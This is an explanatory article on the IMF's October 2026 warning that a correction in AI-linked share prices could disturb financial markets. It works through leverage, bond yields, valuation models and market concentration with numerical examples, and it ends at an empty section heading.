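# The IMF's October 2026 warning on AI share prices and the risk of a market correction

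## The warning and the concepts needed to follow it

On 13 October 2026, at its annual meetings in Bangkok, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned that a fall in the prices of assets linked to artificial intelligence (AI) could disturb financial markets worldwide. The IMF is an organisation of about 190 countries that lends to governments in financial trouble and monitors the world economy. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) set out the warning on the IMF's blog in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*. Companies have been spending heavily on data centres and computer chips, and the firms driving the AI boom have reported exceptional profit growth. If that investment and those profits falter, investors may lose their optimism and set off a correction, which is a marked fall in prices after a rise.

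IMF staff expect such a fall to be worse if AI companies and their investors have borrowed heavily, or if many investors hold shares in the same few companies. They are also concerned about circular financing, in which one AI company funds another that promises to buy the funder's services or chips.

AI matters to the IMF because the boom has been supporting the world economy as well as share prices. Hedgeweek's *IMF warns of AI correction and rising bond yields* reports that the IMF credited AI investment with offsetting some of the economic damage from the war in the Middle East and from uncertainty about government policy. Foreign investors are also more exposed than before. 金融界's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026) reports that Athanasios Vamvakidis, deputy director of the IMF's Monetary and Capital Markets Department, said at the launch that the rest of the world's exposure to American assets,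 particularly AI-related ones, had reached a record.

### The report and its authors

The warning comes from the Global Financial Stability Report (GFSR), the IMF staff's twice-yearly assessment of risks in the world's financial markets and institutions. The IMF published it on the same day as its companion, the World Economic Outlook (WEO), which forecasts growth and inflation. According to the release page for the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026), the report covers current market conditions, problems that could threaten the financial system as a whole, emerging economies' ability to keep borrowing, and the financial consequences of imbalances that the WEO identifies.

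The October 2026 edition, *Resilience, Risk, and Transformation*, has three chapters. Chapter 2, on hedge funds, came out on 6 October. Chapter 3, on tokenization (recording ownership of financial assets as digital tokens), followed on 8 October. Chapter 1, *Beneath the Resilience: Rising Risks, Unresolved Vulnerabilities*, discusses AI share prices. The IMF released it in Bangkok on the morning of 13 October, when it was still the evening of 12 October in Washington.

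The IMF's Monetary and Capital Markets Department coordinates the *Global Financial Stability Report*. In the preface to an earlier edition, the staff wrote that the report's purpose in normal times is to help prevent crises by pointing out policies that could reduce risks to the whole system. Warnings are therefore routine, and the news in each edition is which dangers the staff chose and how they think each would spread.

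The April 2026 edition of the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2026) carries a notice that the views are those of IMF staff, and that the Executive Directors, who represent member countries on the IMF's board, and their national authorities may not share them. The board does discuss the outlook, and the April edition includes an account of that discussion, but the analysis is the staff's own. The October warning is therefore a considered judgement by the IMF's economists that member governments have not endorsed.

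### Why these three risks

IMF staff named the AI correction, a sharp rise in government bond yields, and cyberattacks as three possible near-term causes of a sudden tightening in financial conditions, in which borrowing becomes harder and more expensive across the economy. *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升* (后, 2026), a detailed account for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the staff chose these risks by how likely each was to cause a shock and how severely it could affect markets.

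Those criteria are sensible but leave a good deal to judgement. A risk can qualify because it is fairly probable, very damaging, or some mixture of the two. Vamvakidis and Wu's summary gives no probability for any of the three risks, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the IMF considers an AI correction more likely than a bond-market shock.

A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and its yield is the yearly return that a buyer earns at today's price. Take a government bond that pays $40 a year for ten years and then repays $1,000. Someone who buys it for $1,000 earns 4 per cent a year. If investors start to demand 5 per cent, the payments stay the same, so the price must fall to about $923. A sharp rise in yields therefore causes sharp losses for existing bondholders.

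Vamvakidis and Wu attribute the rise in yields to inflation pressure from higher energy prices, worries about government finances and, in some countries, stronger growth than expected. Central banks have also been raising interest rates. *IMF*, Colliander's (2026) article for the Swedish business site Realtid, reports that by the IMF's count, 14 of 33 major central banks had raised rates since the second quarter of 2026, compared with two in the first quarter. Renewed fears about inflation or public debt could push yields up much faster, which IMF staff see as the second trigger.

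The bond risk and the AI risk are connected. Investors value a company by the profits they expect from it, and they count distant profits for less than near ones because money in hand could earn interest in the meantime. At an interest rate of 4 per cent, a profit of $100 due in ten years is worth about $68 today. At 5 per cent it is worth about $61, roughly a tenth less. A profit due next year loses only about 1 per cent of its present value from the same change. Shares whose prices depend on profits far in the future are therefore the most sensitive to yields, and many AI investments depend on such profits. Vamvakidis and Wu say more generally that higher yields could reduce the value of other assets, including AI-related ones. There is also some pressure in the other direction, as the recent surge of borrowing by AI companies may reportedly compete with governments for the same investors'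 money.

The case for including cyberattacks is that finance now runs on shared digital systems. An attack on a large bank, a payment network, a cloud provider or widely used software could stop people from paying, trading or reaching their deposits, and the disruption could spread between institutions. In more than 70 per cent of the cases reported so far in 2026, according to Vamvakidis and Wu, software makers had almost no time to repair a flaw before attackers exploited it. That is more than double the share in 2021, when makers typically had close to 300 days. Advanced AI models could speed up both attack and defence. This link to AI is separate from the one involving share prices, and a cyberattack could happen in a year when AI shares did very well.

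### From a fall in prices to a shortage of credit

According to the IMF, these risks do not necessarily threaten financial stability on their own, but they could do so "if they are amplified by underlying vulnerabilities", as quoted in World Socialist Web Site's *IMF report details a financial system with rising risks and vulnerabilities* (2026). A trigger is an event that moves prices, such as a run of disappointing profits. An amplifier is an existing weakness that makes the movement larger or spreads it elsewhere. The same trigger can produce a bad month for shareholders or a financial crisis, depending on which amplifiers are present.

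The sequence begins with share prices. A share is a small piece of ownership in a company, and its price is what the latest buyer paid for one. If a company has one billion shares and the last one sold for $100, its market value is $100 billion. If bad news arrives and the next share sells for $80, the market value immediately drops to $80 billion, even though few owners have sold. These losses on paper can still matter, because people who feel poorer tend to spend less and companies with falling share prices tend to invest less. Vamvakidis warned of both effects, Hedgeweek reported. An AI correction could therefore slow the economy somewhat even if the financial system withstood it.

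Amplification starts when some owners have borrowed. Leverage is the use of borrowed money or derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) to hold more assets than one's own funds would buy. An investor with $100 who borrows another $100 can buy $200 of shares. If the shares fall by 20 per cent, they are worth $160, the debt is still $100, and the investor has $60 left, a loss of 40 per cent. If the investor had borrowed $400 instead, the same fall would have wiped out the entire $100.

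The lender may protect itself with a margin call, a demand for more collateral after the assets bought with a loan have lost value. If the loan agreement in the example requires the investor's own stake to be at least 40 per cent of the holding, the fall breaches that limit, because the stake is now $60 out of $160, or 37.5 per cent. The investor can restore the ratio by repaying $4 of the loan in cash. Without spare cash, the investor has to sell $10 of shares and use the proceeds to repay part of the debt.

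Ten dollars is a small amount, but every other borrower who holds the same shares gets a similar margin call on the same day. Their sales push the price down further, which triggers more calls. This can happen without anyone changing their mind about AI. Concentrated holdings add to the risk because more borrowers have to sell the same shares at once.

In July 2026 the hedge fund Situational Awareness lost money on concentrated, heavily leveraged AI positions, which led to margin calls and then forced sales. Colliander reports that the IMF used the fund as an example of the danger. The case shows that losses can force a leveraged fund to sell. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if many funds were in the same position, because other investors were still able to buy what this one had to sell.

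Circular financing can spread losses through company accounts instead of loan agreements. Suppose a chip maker invests in a young AI company that has promised to buy the chip maker's products. If the young company gets into trouble, the chip maker has to lower both its sales forecast and the value of its investment at the same time. Any debt raised for the deal also looks less safe.

Losses become a problem for everyone else when they reach the institutions that supply credit. Alongside banks, a growing share of this credit comes from nonbank financial institutions, such as hedge funds, pension funds, insurers and private credit funds. For example, a private credit fund might collect $50 million from pension schemes and lend it directly to a manufacturer, much as a bank would, but without taking deposits. Some private credit funds have promised to lend on demand. Vamvakidis and Wu point out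 that if financial conditions tighten, many borrowers could call on those promises just when the funds are short of cash, and the companies most in need of credit could be unable to get it. Pension funds and insurers also increasingly rely on the same asset managers, which makes them more likely to sell at the same time.

In the last step, lenders cut lending even to firms and households with no stake in AI. This happens only if the earlier steps are strong enough, and often they are not. The executive summary of the April 2026 edition, the IMF's *Global Financial Markets Confront the War in the Middle East*, distinguished market turmoil from the channels through which it could lead to instability, and reported that markets had corrected in an orderly way. More recently, Hedgeweek notes, hedge funds reduced their short-term borrowing against government bonds without causing wider trouble.

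The distinction also helps to explain why the IMF sounds more worried than it did a year earlier. In October 2025 its chief economist at the time, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, told Reuters that companies were funding the AI boom mostly with their own capital rather than loans, so a correction need not spread to the financial system. Colliander compares that remark with the new report. The possible trigger, disappointment about AI, is much the same in both years, but borrowing has grown since, so Gourinchas's reassurance has become harder to repeat.

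### A risk without a date

The IMF described what could follow if investment and profits weakened, but it did not predict that AI shares will fall. Its only indication of when such a weakening might happen was "near-term". It would therefore be a mistake to treat a correction next month as proof that the staff were right about the amplifiers, or another year of rising prices as proof that the warning was wrong.

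Some readers have taken the warning as a stronger claim. The article on the World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist outlet hostile to the IMF's whole outlook, says the report treats another financial crisis as certain and considers only where it will start. That seems to go beyond the text, given the conditional wording that the article itself quotes. People can prepare for an event they think fairly unlikely, as they do when they buy fire insurance.

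IMF staff were fairly positive about the present. They called markets resilient and attributed this to solid growth and strong company earnings. According to 后, they also credited the strong core balance sheets of banks and companies, meaning that they own comfortably more than they owe. The main AI companies have so far been profitable, which has eased some of the concern about their share prices. Households in many countries have less debt and more wealth than they used to, so the IMF thinks they are unlikely to start a crisis. A fall in share or house prices could still reduce their spending, though, and would hit poorer households disproportionately hard.

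The staff nevertheless cautioned investors against complacency. Some institutions can be weak even when balance sheets are strong in aggregate. In the IMF's test of the world's banks, the system as a whole withstood a hypothetical shock that included an AI correction, but a sizeable minority of banks were left short of capital.

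## How the IMF measures whether shares are overpriced

A share's price alone doesn't show whether it is overpriced. A $500 share may be cheap if the company earns $100 a share every year. IMF staff therefore compare prices with the profits that analysts expect, with the return on government bonds, and with a statistical estimate of what shares ought to cost. All three comparisons rely on forecasts of company profits, which is a serious limitation when the worry about AI is that those forecasts may be too high.

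### Price against expected profit

The simplest measure is the forward price-earnings ratio, a share's price divided by the profit per share that analysts expect over the next year. If a share costs $100 and analysts expect a profit of $4 per share, the ratio is 25. The same calculation works for an index such as the S&P 500, which tracks about 500 large American companies. IMF staff can rank today's ratio against past ones.

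The October 2025 Global Financial Stability Report put the S&P 500's forward price-to-earnings ratio at about the 96th percentile since 1990, meaning that American shares had been cheaper relative to expected profits about 96 per cent of the time. They were also more expensive on this measure than shares in other advanced economies and in emerging markets.

A high ranking does not prove that shares are overpriced. The staff cautioned that a simple comparison with the past may mislead because the economy and the stock market have changed so much over the decades. Investors will reasonably pay more for a dollar of profit from a fast-growing software company than from a slow-growing steelmaker, so an index with more software companies should have a higher ratio. Interest rates also affect what the ratio should be, and one needs some idea of that figure to judge whether 25 is too high.

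### How the price depends on expectations

Suppose an investor buys a share at price P and expects a payout of D in a year's time. The investor also expects the payout and the share price to grow at the same rate, g, every year. After one year the investor has D in cash and a share worth P(1 + g), so the return is D/P + g. If investors require a return of r before they will buy, the price has to settle where D/P + g equals r. Rearranged, that gives:

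P = D/(r − g)

With a payout of $3, a required return (r) of 8 per cent and growth (g) of 5 per cent, the difference between r and g is 3 percentage points. The price is therefore $3 divided by 0.03, or $100. The table shows how the price changes when investors' assumptions shift by one percentage point.

| Required return (r) | Expected growth (g) | Price as a multiple of D | Price if D is $3 | Change |
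|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5% | 33 | $100 | |
| 8% | 4% | 25 | $75 | −25% |
| 9% | 5% | 25 | $75 | −25% |
| 9% | 4% | 20 | $60 | −40% |

In the last row the share loses 40 per cent of its value even though next year's payout is still $3. Investors now expect slightly slower growth (g) and require a slightly higher return (r). Because the original gap between r and g was so narrow, small changes to either have a large effect on the price.

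These multiples are higher than the company's price-earnings ratios because companies usually pay out only part of their profits. If this company pays out 60 per cent, its profit is $5 a share and its price-earnings ratio falls from 20 in the first row to 12 in the last.

Under the formula, higher bond yields also lower the share prices of fast-growing companies, including many in AI, more than those of slower-growing ones. Investors can buy government bonds instead of shares, so the return they require on shares, r, is the bond yield plus an extra return for the risk. If yields rise by one percentage point and nothing else changes, r rises by the same amount and the price of the share in the table falls by 25 per cent. The share price of a company with expected growth of only 2 per cent would fall by 14 per cent, from about 17 times its payout to about 14 times.

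The formula assumes one growth rate for ever, and it cannot be used if g is as high as r. No company can grow by 20 per cent a year indefinitely, so analysts who value fast-growing companies usually assume rapid growth at first and slower growth in later stages.

### The extra return over bonds

The equity risk premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares over government bonds. In the first row of the table, the share has an expected return of 8 per cent, made up of 3 per cent from the payout and 5 per cent from growth. If government bonds yield 6 per cent, the premium is 2 percentage points. A small premium means that investors are accepting little reward for the risk of owning shares, which can be a sign of complacency.

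Nobody can observe the premium directly, because it depends on the growth investors expect. If growth in the example turns out to be 4 per cent, the return on shares bought at $100 is 7 per cent, and the premium is 1 percentage point instead of 2. An investor whose growth forecasts are too optimistic will therefore overestimate the premium.

In the April 2026 edition, IMF staff used a multi-stage version of the payout formula to work out why share prices had risen since the previous October. They divided each country's gains among changes in profits and profit forecasts, interest rates, and the equity risk premium. In advanced economies, better profit expectations accounted for most of the rise. In emerging markets, a shrinking risk premium played a large part, meaning that investors there had become willing to accept less compensation for risk. In the note to the chart, the staff call the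 calculation a "three-step dividend discount model" but do not give the growth rates assumed at each step.

Share prices that rise because investors have stopped worrying can fall if investors start worrying again. A rise that comes from better profit forecasts is healthier, provided the forecasts are right.

### The staff model

IMF staff also try to estimate the price that economic conditions would justify, then subtract it from the actual price. *Technical Note on Asset Valuation Models* (Antoshin, Deghi and colleagues, 2019) sets out the method, and the October 2025 and April 2026 editions both refer to it.

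They start from the payout formula and split the required return into three parts. The first is the average short-term interest rate that investors expect over the coming years. The second is the term premium, the extra yield that investors want for tying up their money in a long-term bond. The third is the equity risk premium. Antoshin and colleagues then assume that the expected short-term rate is roughly equal to expected growth, so that the two cancel out:

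P = D/(term premium + equity risk premium)

In the running example, the required return of 8 per cent could consist of an expected short-term rate of 5 per cent, a term premium of 1 per cent and an equity risk premium of 2 per cent. With growth at 5 per cent, the denominator is 3 per cent and the price is again $100.

This version helps distinguish harmful rises in bond yields from less harmful ones. If yields rise because the economy is growing faster than expected, company profits should grow faster too, and the two effects on the share price may roughly offset each other. The same can be true of inflation if companies can raise their own prices. A higher term premium has no such offset, so if it rises from 1 to 2 per cent, the price falls to $75.

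The IMF attributed the rise in ten-year yields since the start of the war in the Middle East partly to higher expected short-term rates and partly to higher term premiums. Term premiums were near the top of their historical range, especially in advanced economies, and the IMF linked them mainly to renewed worries about government deficits and debt. Such worries give investors no reason to expect faster growth at AI companies. Vamvakidis and Wu add that yields may be returning to their levels before the global financial crisis. If so, the pressure on share prices could last.

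To apply the formula, Antoshin and colleagues measured expected profits as the average of analysts' forecasts for the next 12 and 18 months. They also tried expected dividends, but profits worked better. The equity risk premium cannot be observed, so they substituted disagreement among analysts, measured as the standard deviation of their profit forecasts, reasoning that investors want more compensation when the future is less certain. For interest rates, they used either government bond yields or the difference between long-term and three-month yields. The difference worked better for the United States and the euro area.

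They then ran a regression, a statistical method that finds the combination of inputs that best matches past prices:

P = β₀ + β₁E + β₂θ + β₃I + ε

E stands for expected profits, θ for analysts' disagreement and I for the interest-rate measure. The β terms are weights estimated from the historical data. The last term, ε, is the difference between the actual price and the price the other terms predict. Antoshin and colleagues interpret a positive ε as overvaluation and a negative one as undervaluation.

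Each input could reasonably be measured in more than one way, so the IMF ran the regression with every combination of measures. For the United States, it used two profit forecasts, two measures of disagreement and three interest-rate gaps, which makes twelve versions if each uses one measure of each kind. The final fair value is a weighted average of all the versions, with more weight on those that fit the past better.

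The method estimated that in September 2019 American shares were overpriced by 15.1 per cent and Japanese shares by 22.7 per cent. The other six markets it covered were within 4 per cent of fair value. Global Macro Monitor's *Most Overvalued Equity Markets* (2019) quotes the IMF's explanation of the American result: share prices had risen since April, but the model's estimate of fair value had fallen because growing uncertainty about future profits outweighed lower interest rates and an expected recovery in earnings.

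The staff have since extended the model to give a range for fair value as well as a central figure. For each date, they now produce 3,600 estimates by repeatedly drawing random samples from the previous five years of weekly data.

### Weaknesses of the model

Antoshin and colleagues acknowledged that their results depend on which fundamentals they chose and how they specified the model. The model explained 93 per cent of the variation in American share prices, but only 53 per cent in the euro area and 45 per cent in Japan. Even the American figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because share prices and profits have both risen over the long run, and any two rising series tend to match. The staff ran additional statistical tests to guard against that problem.

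The readings can also move quickly, so a regulator could have drawn a very different conclusion from the latest month's reading than from the latest quarter's. When the staff divided each country's gap by the normal volatility of its share prices, Japan scored 3.7 for the month, the highest of the eight markets, but −0.1 for the quarter. Britain scored 0.0 for the month and 2.9 for the quarter.

A more basic problem is that this kind of regression compares prices with their own past. The weights are chosen to fit the sample, so the errors average out to about zero. The model can identify months when shares were expensive compared with the rest of the period, but it cannot show that they were too expensive throughout. This was a minor concern when the American data went back to 1990, but it matters more with a five-year window, because the October 2025 estimates rest on prices since about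 October 2020. If investors were too enthusiastic about AI for much of that time, some of their enthusiasm is now built into the model's estimate of normal prices.

Another problem is that the model measures risk by how much analysts disagree. In a boom, analysts may all become optimistic together. Their forecasts then differ less, so the measured risk premium falls and the estimated fair value rises, whether or not their optimism is justified.

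The profit forecasts extend only 18 months ahead, while much of the expected payoff from AI would come later. This could bias the result in either direction. Shares may look overpriced when investors are correctly anticipating large profits in the 2030s, or reasonably priced when the forecast profits depend on a short burst of spending on data centres.

### From October 2025 to October 2026

The October 2025 report was the most explicit of the three about share prices, describing the prices of risky assets as "well above fundamentals". In the staff model, the S&P 500's fair forward ratio was at about the 81st percentile since 1990, while the actual ratio was at the 96th. The IMF put the overvaluation at "about 10 percentage points". According to a note, this figure is the percentage difference between actual and fair value, so it is separate from the 15-place difference between the two percentiles.

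An overvaluation of 10 per cent is fairly modest, since prices would need to fall by only about 9 per cent to return to fair value. The staff also noted that the gap had been larger in several earlier episodes, including the dot-com bubble in internet shares, which burst in 2000.

This comparison is only partly reassuring. Prices would fall by 9 per cent if they returned to fair value and the forecasts behind that value were correct. If the forecasts proved too optimistic, fair value would drop as well, and prices could fall much further. The payout formula shows how quickly that can happen. The October 2025 report's much-quoted warning of a "sudden, sharp correction" was about this possibility, that the largest companies might fail to produce the returns investors expected. The staff were also more worried about the market's dependence on a few companies, which had exceeded its dot-com level,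 than about valuations.

By April 2026, valuations looked high in more countries. Forward ratios had been close to historic highs in many countries before the war in the Middle East began in late February. The IMF staff model put prices above fair value in most advanced economies, though again by much less than at past peaks.

In a footnote to the same chapter, the staff also calculated how fast profits would have to grow for price-earnings ratios to return to their ten-year medians by 2027. The answer was close to 30 per cent a year for the S&P 500 and 35 per cent for the Nasdaq, which has a higher proportion of technology companies. Analysts expected much slower growth. The footnote does not specify what would happen to share prices in the meantime, but the simplest reading is that they stay flat. In that case, a year of 30 per cent profit growth would bring a ratio of 26 down to 20.

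This calculation is easier to interpret than the model because readers can judge whether such growth is plausible. Its own weakness is that there is no strong reason why ratios must return to their ten-year median. That decade included several years of very low interest rates, so if yields stay high, the appropriate ratio could be below the median.

By October 2026, profits at the main AI companies had somewhat eased the staff's concern about valuations. It is hard to say by how much, because neither 后's account nor Vamvakidis and Wu's summary gives a new percentile or model estimate. 金融界 reports that the IMF still listed AI companies' high valuations among its reasons for considering financial risks elevated.

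### How a ratio can fall while the risk grows

These two judgements are compatible. Suppose a share costs $100 and analysts expect a profit of $4, which gives a ratio of 25. A year later the share has risen to $130, but analysts expect a profit of $6.50. The ratio has fallen to 20, so the share looks cheaper.

Suppose the new forecast is wrong and the company earns $4 after all. If investors continue to pay 20 times profits, the price drops to $80, a fall of 38 per cent. They may well pay less, because the company no longer looks likely to grow rapidly. At 15 times profits, the share would be worth $60, less than half its peak. A year earlier, a $4 profit would not have lowered the price, because investors expected it.

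The staff model also has this problem. The staff calculate a fair price-earnings ratio by estimating a fair price and dividing it by expected profits, and the same profit forecasts help determine the fair price. If analysts become too optimistic, the actual ratio falls and the estimated fair price rises, so the shares look more reasonable on both measures.

Share prices appear to have become more dependent on profit forecasts. In October 2025 the IMF observed that share prices had risen faster than expected profits since that April. Over the following months, according to the April 2026 analysis, improved profit expectations became the main support for prices in advanced economies. During 2025 analysts lowered their forecasts of profit margins for most companies in the S&P 500, partly because of American tariffs, but raised them for the Magnificent Seven (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft,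 Nvidia and Tesla).

None of this shows that the forecasts are too high. These companies' profits have so far been real and large, unlike those of many internet companies in 1999. IANS's *IMF warns AI boom could spark market turmoil* (2026) describes the IMF's concern that investment, borrowing and profit expectations could outpace actual productivity gains. Valuation ratios cannot show whether this has happened, because the answer depends on how useful AI is and how much revenue it brings in.

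### What share prices did after the warnings

The IMF's record in forecasting share prices is hard to judge, partly because it has not tried to build one. Its warnings can still be roughly compared with how share prices later moved.

The next large worldwide fall in share prices after the October 2019 report came in early 2020, with the COVID pandemic. Nobody could have predicted the pandemic from the valuation model, so the fall does not show that the IMF's warning about American shares was right.

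The IMF issued its October 2025 warning on the 14th. The S&P 500 fell by 0.85 per cent that morning, according to the Investing.com article *IMF Warns US Stocks Are Overpriced and Overdue for Sharp Correction* (2025). New trade tensions between the United States and China had contributed to the fall, so it is unclear whether the warning had any effect. The index was still up 11 per cent for the year, well behind the gains of 22 per cent in Germany's main index and 50 per cent in South Korea's. The word "overdue" in the article's headline is misleading because it implies a timetable, which the IMF had not given.

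Global share prices did not correct that autumn. Strong profits and heavy AI investment helped them keep rising for several months, and they were near record highs when the war began in late February 2026. They then fell, but the IMF described the decline as relatively contained. It was smaller than the falls after the American tariff announcements of April 2025, the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and the start of the pandemic. IMF staff thought that many investors were reducing their holdings without betting on further falls, perhaps because they expected a short war.

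By October 2026 AI shares had again outperformed the rest of the market. Vamvakidis said that share performance outside AI had been mixed that year (葛, 2026, *IMF答一财：AI概念股若遭抛售恐殃及实体经济，宏观政策“救市”空间严重受限*). The Magnificent Seven's combined market value had risen by more than 50 per cent in two years, according to 金融界. That period began a year before the October 2025 warning, so the figure does not measure how much an investor who sold in response would have missed.

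Semiconductor shares fell on 13 October 2026, the day of the latest warning. According to 金融界, a more immediate cause than the IMF's report was a remark by the head of Broadcom, a large chip company, comparing many AI investors to gamblers in a casino. Reports that CXMT, a Chinese maker of memory chips, was making good progress with a new design also hurt South Korean technology shares. Price movements between then and early December cannot test a warning about investment and profits, because they cover less than eight weeks.

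### The objection about timing

Critics can reasonably argue that such warnings are of little use without a date, because shares can remain expensive for years. Suppose an index stands at 100 when a warning is published, climbs to 130 and then falls by 20 per cent to 104. The warning correctly predicted a large fall, but an investor who sold at 100 and held cash would have done slightly worse than one who ignored it, before counting dividends and interest.

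The IMF says it is trying to judge how much damage a shock would do. In the foreword to the April 2026 edition, it argued that policymakers cannot judge risk from recent market performance alone and also need to examine weaknesses, such as leverage, that could amplify a shock. Vamvakidis made a similar argument at the October launch. According to 葛, he said that the severity of a correction would depend on the details, and that the main concern was how widely its effects could spread.

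An estimate of possible losses gives bank regulators what they need, because they have to decide how much capital a bank should hold before anyone knows when the bank will need it. The estimate is less helpful to a pension saver who wants to know whether to sell.

It also does not cover everything the staff have claimed. Antoshin and colleagues wrote that large mispricings tend to increase the risk of a sudden fall, and the IMF made a similar point in its October 2025 report about the probability of disorderly corrections when shocks occur. Those claims are about the likelihood of a fall as well as its size. The IMF has published probabilities in other areas, including an October 2025 estimate of a 5 per cent chance that world economic growth over the following year would be below 0.5 per cent. A comparable estimate for share prices would make the valuation warnings much easier to check.

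The market declines during the war in spring 2026 are a limited test of the claim that high valuations make falls larger. Emerging markets fell furthest, particularly those that import energy, followed by Europe and then the United States, even though American shares were expensive relative to those in emerging markets. Exposure to oil prices seems to have mattered more than valuation. But the shock came from energy, and the United States was relatively well protected against it. A disappointment about AI profits would hit the most expensive shares directly, so the spring declines do not show how those shares would respond to one.

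## How much of the stock market rests on AI companies

How far the American stock market would fall if AI disappointed investors depends partly on how much of the market AI companies make up. The usual rough measure is the weight of the Magnificent Seven in the S&P 500, which 金融界 puts at more than 35 per cent in October 2026, up from 12 per cent ten years earlier.

These figures may not be the IMF's. The article cites the Global Financial Stability Report for the general point that big American technology companies make up a growing part of the stock market. Its next paragraph gives the two percentages without attribution, and also says that the group's combined value grew by more than half over two years. Vamvakidis and Wu give no index weights in their summary. All three numbers are best treated as the journalist's, although the journalist may have taken them from the report.

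The current weight is plausible. The IMF's figure in October 2025 was 33 per cent, and CaixaBank Research, the research arm of a Spanish bank, put the weight at around 35 per cent in around late 2025. The weight has therefore probably not changed much since the IMF's October 2025 warning.

The change over ten years is much larger. The seven companies went from 12 to 35 per cent of the index, which means their value relative to the other companies roughly quadrupled. If the other companies' combined value doubled over the decade, the value of the seven rose roughly eightfold.

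This comparison exaggerates how much more concentrated the market has become, because it relies on hindsight. The nickname "Magnificent Seven" dates from 2023, when these companies had already done very well. In 2016 some of the largest companies in the index were in oil, healthcare and consumer goods, and Tesla was not in the index at all. A fairer test would compare the seven largest companies today with the seven largest in 2016.

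### How a company gets its weight

The S&P 500 weights companies by market value, counting only the shares that the public can trade. A company's weight is its market value divided by the index's total. If the index is worth $60 trillion and one company is worth $3 trillion, that company's weight is 5 per cent, and a 10 per cent fall in its share price lowers the index by 0.5 per cent. The same fall at a company with a weight of 0.1 per cent would lower the index by only 0.01 per cent.

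An index fund tries to match the index by holding every company in proportion to its weight. Suppose a fund has $1,000, with $350 in the Magnificent Seven and $650 in everything else. If the seven rise by 20 per cent and the others do not move, the holding in the seven grows to $420 and the fund to $1,070. The seven's share of the fund rises from 35 to 39 per cent without the manager buying any shares.

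A saver who puts $100 into the fund will have about $39 invested in the seven companies. The fund buys the same small fraction of every company's tradable shares, so it doesn't favour the largest companies relative to their size.

Withdrawals from an index fund are also split across the whole index. If a saver who is worried about AI takes $100 out of an S&P 500 fund, the fund sells about $35 of shares in the Magnificent Seven and $65 in other companies, including supermarkets and railways. Nervous savers can therefore spread an AI sell-off to shares that have little to do with AI. A fall in prices alone does not force an ordinary index fund to sell, since it usually has no loan to repay.

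Many American households own shares in these companies through index funds, without having chosen them. In October 2025 IMF staff estimated that shares made up about 30 per cent of US households' total assets, and that the proportion had been rising since the global financial crisis. Much of the increase was in funds that follow benchmark indices, especially the S&P 500, often inside workplace retirement accounts. Someone who opened such an account ten years ago and never changed it now has far more of it invested in a few technology companies.

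### What a fall in seven companies does to the index

The effect on the index can be worked out from the weights. If w is the combined weight of the Magnificent Seven, m is the percentage change in their value and o is the percentage change in the value of the other companies, then:

Change in the index = w × m + (1 − w) × o

If shares in the seven companies fell by 30 per cent and all other shares held steady, the index would fall by 10.5 per cent (0.35 × 30) at the companies' current weight of 35 per cent. A decade ago, when their weight was 12 per cent, the same fall would have lowered the index by 3.6 per cent, about a third as much.

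Fortune (2025) put the combined market value of the seven companies at about $21.5 trillion in mid-November 2025. A 30 per cent fall from that level would reduce it by about $6.5 trillion.

Shares in other companies could rise if investors moved their money out of AI and into the rest of the market. A gain of about 16 per cent in those shares would leave the index where it started. A gain that large seems unlikely during a crash, but smaller gains would reduce the index's fall.

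It is probably more realistic to assume that the other shares fall too. The table shows how the index changes in each case if the Magnificent Seven lose 30 per cent.

| Fall in the other shares | Index fall with the seven at 35% | Index fall with the seven at 12% | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.5% | 3.6% | 6.9 |
| 10% | 17.0% | 12.4% | 4.6 |
| 20% | 23.5% | 21.2% | 2.3 |
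| 30% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 0 |

As losses spread to other shares, the index falls further, but the weight of the seven companies matters less. If every share drops by 30 per cent, so does the index, however concentrated it is. Concentration is most dangerous when only a few large companies are in trouble, because their losses can then pull down the whole index. In a general panic, the reasons the other shares are falling matter more than concentration.

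Vamvakidis gave reasons why an AI correction might or might not spread to other shares. 葛 reports him saying that investors had so far distinguished well between sectors, so the first round of a correction would not necessarily affect other shares. But the economy has come to depend on AI investment and on the wealth that AI shares have created. He also said investors' appetite for risk was very strong. If the AI boom ended, they might cut their risky holdings in general and demand higher returns for lending to companies, which would hurt the economy and, in turn, other share prices. The first row of the table is therefore closer to his account of the first round, and the lower rows are closer to what he said might follow. He did not say how large either effect would be.

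### The comparison with the dot-com bubble

In October 2025 IMF staff reported that concentration in the S&P 500 was at a record high and substantially higher than during the dot-com bubble. The information technology sector made up 35 per cent of the index, similar to its share during the bubble, but this time the Magnificent Seven alone made up 33 per cent.

These two percentages cover different groups of companies. Under the standard industry classification, only Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia belong to the information technology sector. Alphabet and Meta count as communication services, and Amazon and Tesla as consumer businesses. Alphabet and Meta were in the technology sector until they were reclassified in 2018, so under the old definition the sector's weight today would be well above 35 per cent.

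The staff based their comparison on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure that economists also use to judge whether a few firms dominate an industry. It is the sum of the squared weights of all the companies:

H = w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²

Because the weights are squared, a company with a weight of 5 per cent adds 25 times as much to H as one with a weight of 1 per cent. The IMF then reports 1/H, the number of equally sized companies that would produce the same concentration. If all 500 companies were the same size, each would have a weight of 0.2 per cent, H would be 0.002 and 1/H would be 500.

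If seven companies instead have a weight of 5 per cent each and the other 493 share the remaining 65 per cent equally, H is about 0.018 and the effective number is about 54. By this measure, the 500-company index is as concentrated as one with about 54 companies of equal size.

To compare countries, the staff divided the effective number of companies in each index by the actual number. By this measure, concentration in the S&P 500 had risen by about 20 percentage points in ten years, equivalent to losing around 100 effective companies out of 500. Concentration had risen far less in the main indices of the euro area, Japan, Britain and China.

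This measure avoids the problem of hindsight because it counts whichever companies were large at each date, but it does not account for what they do. Seven large companies in unrelated industries would get the same score as seven that all depend on AI. If the seven in the example always rose and fell together, it would be more accurate to count them as one company with a weight of 35 per cent, and the effective number would drop from 54 to about 8. The true figure is somewhere between the two, depending on how similar the companies are.

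Record concentration makes the index more vulnerable if the largest companies disappoint investors, but it is not evidence that they will or that share prices are too high.

### Why the Magnificent Seven are a rough guide to AI

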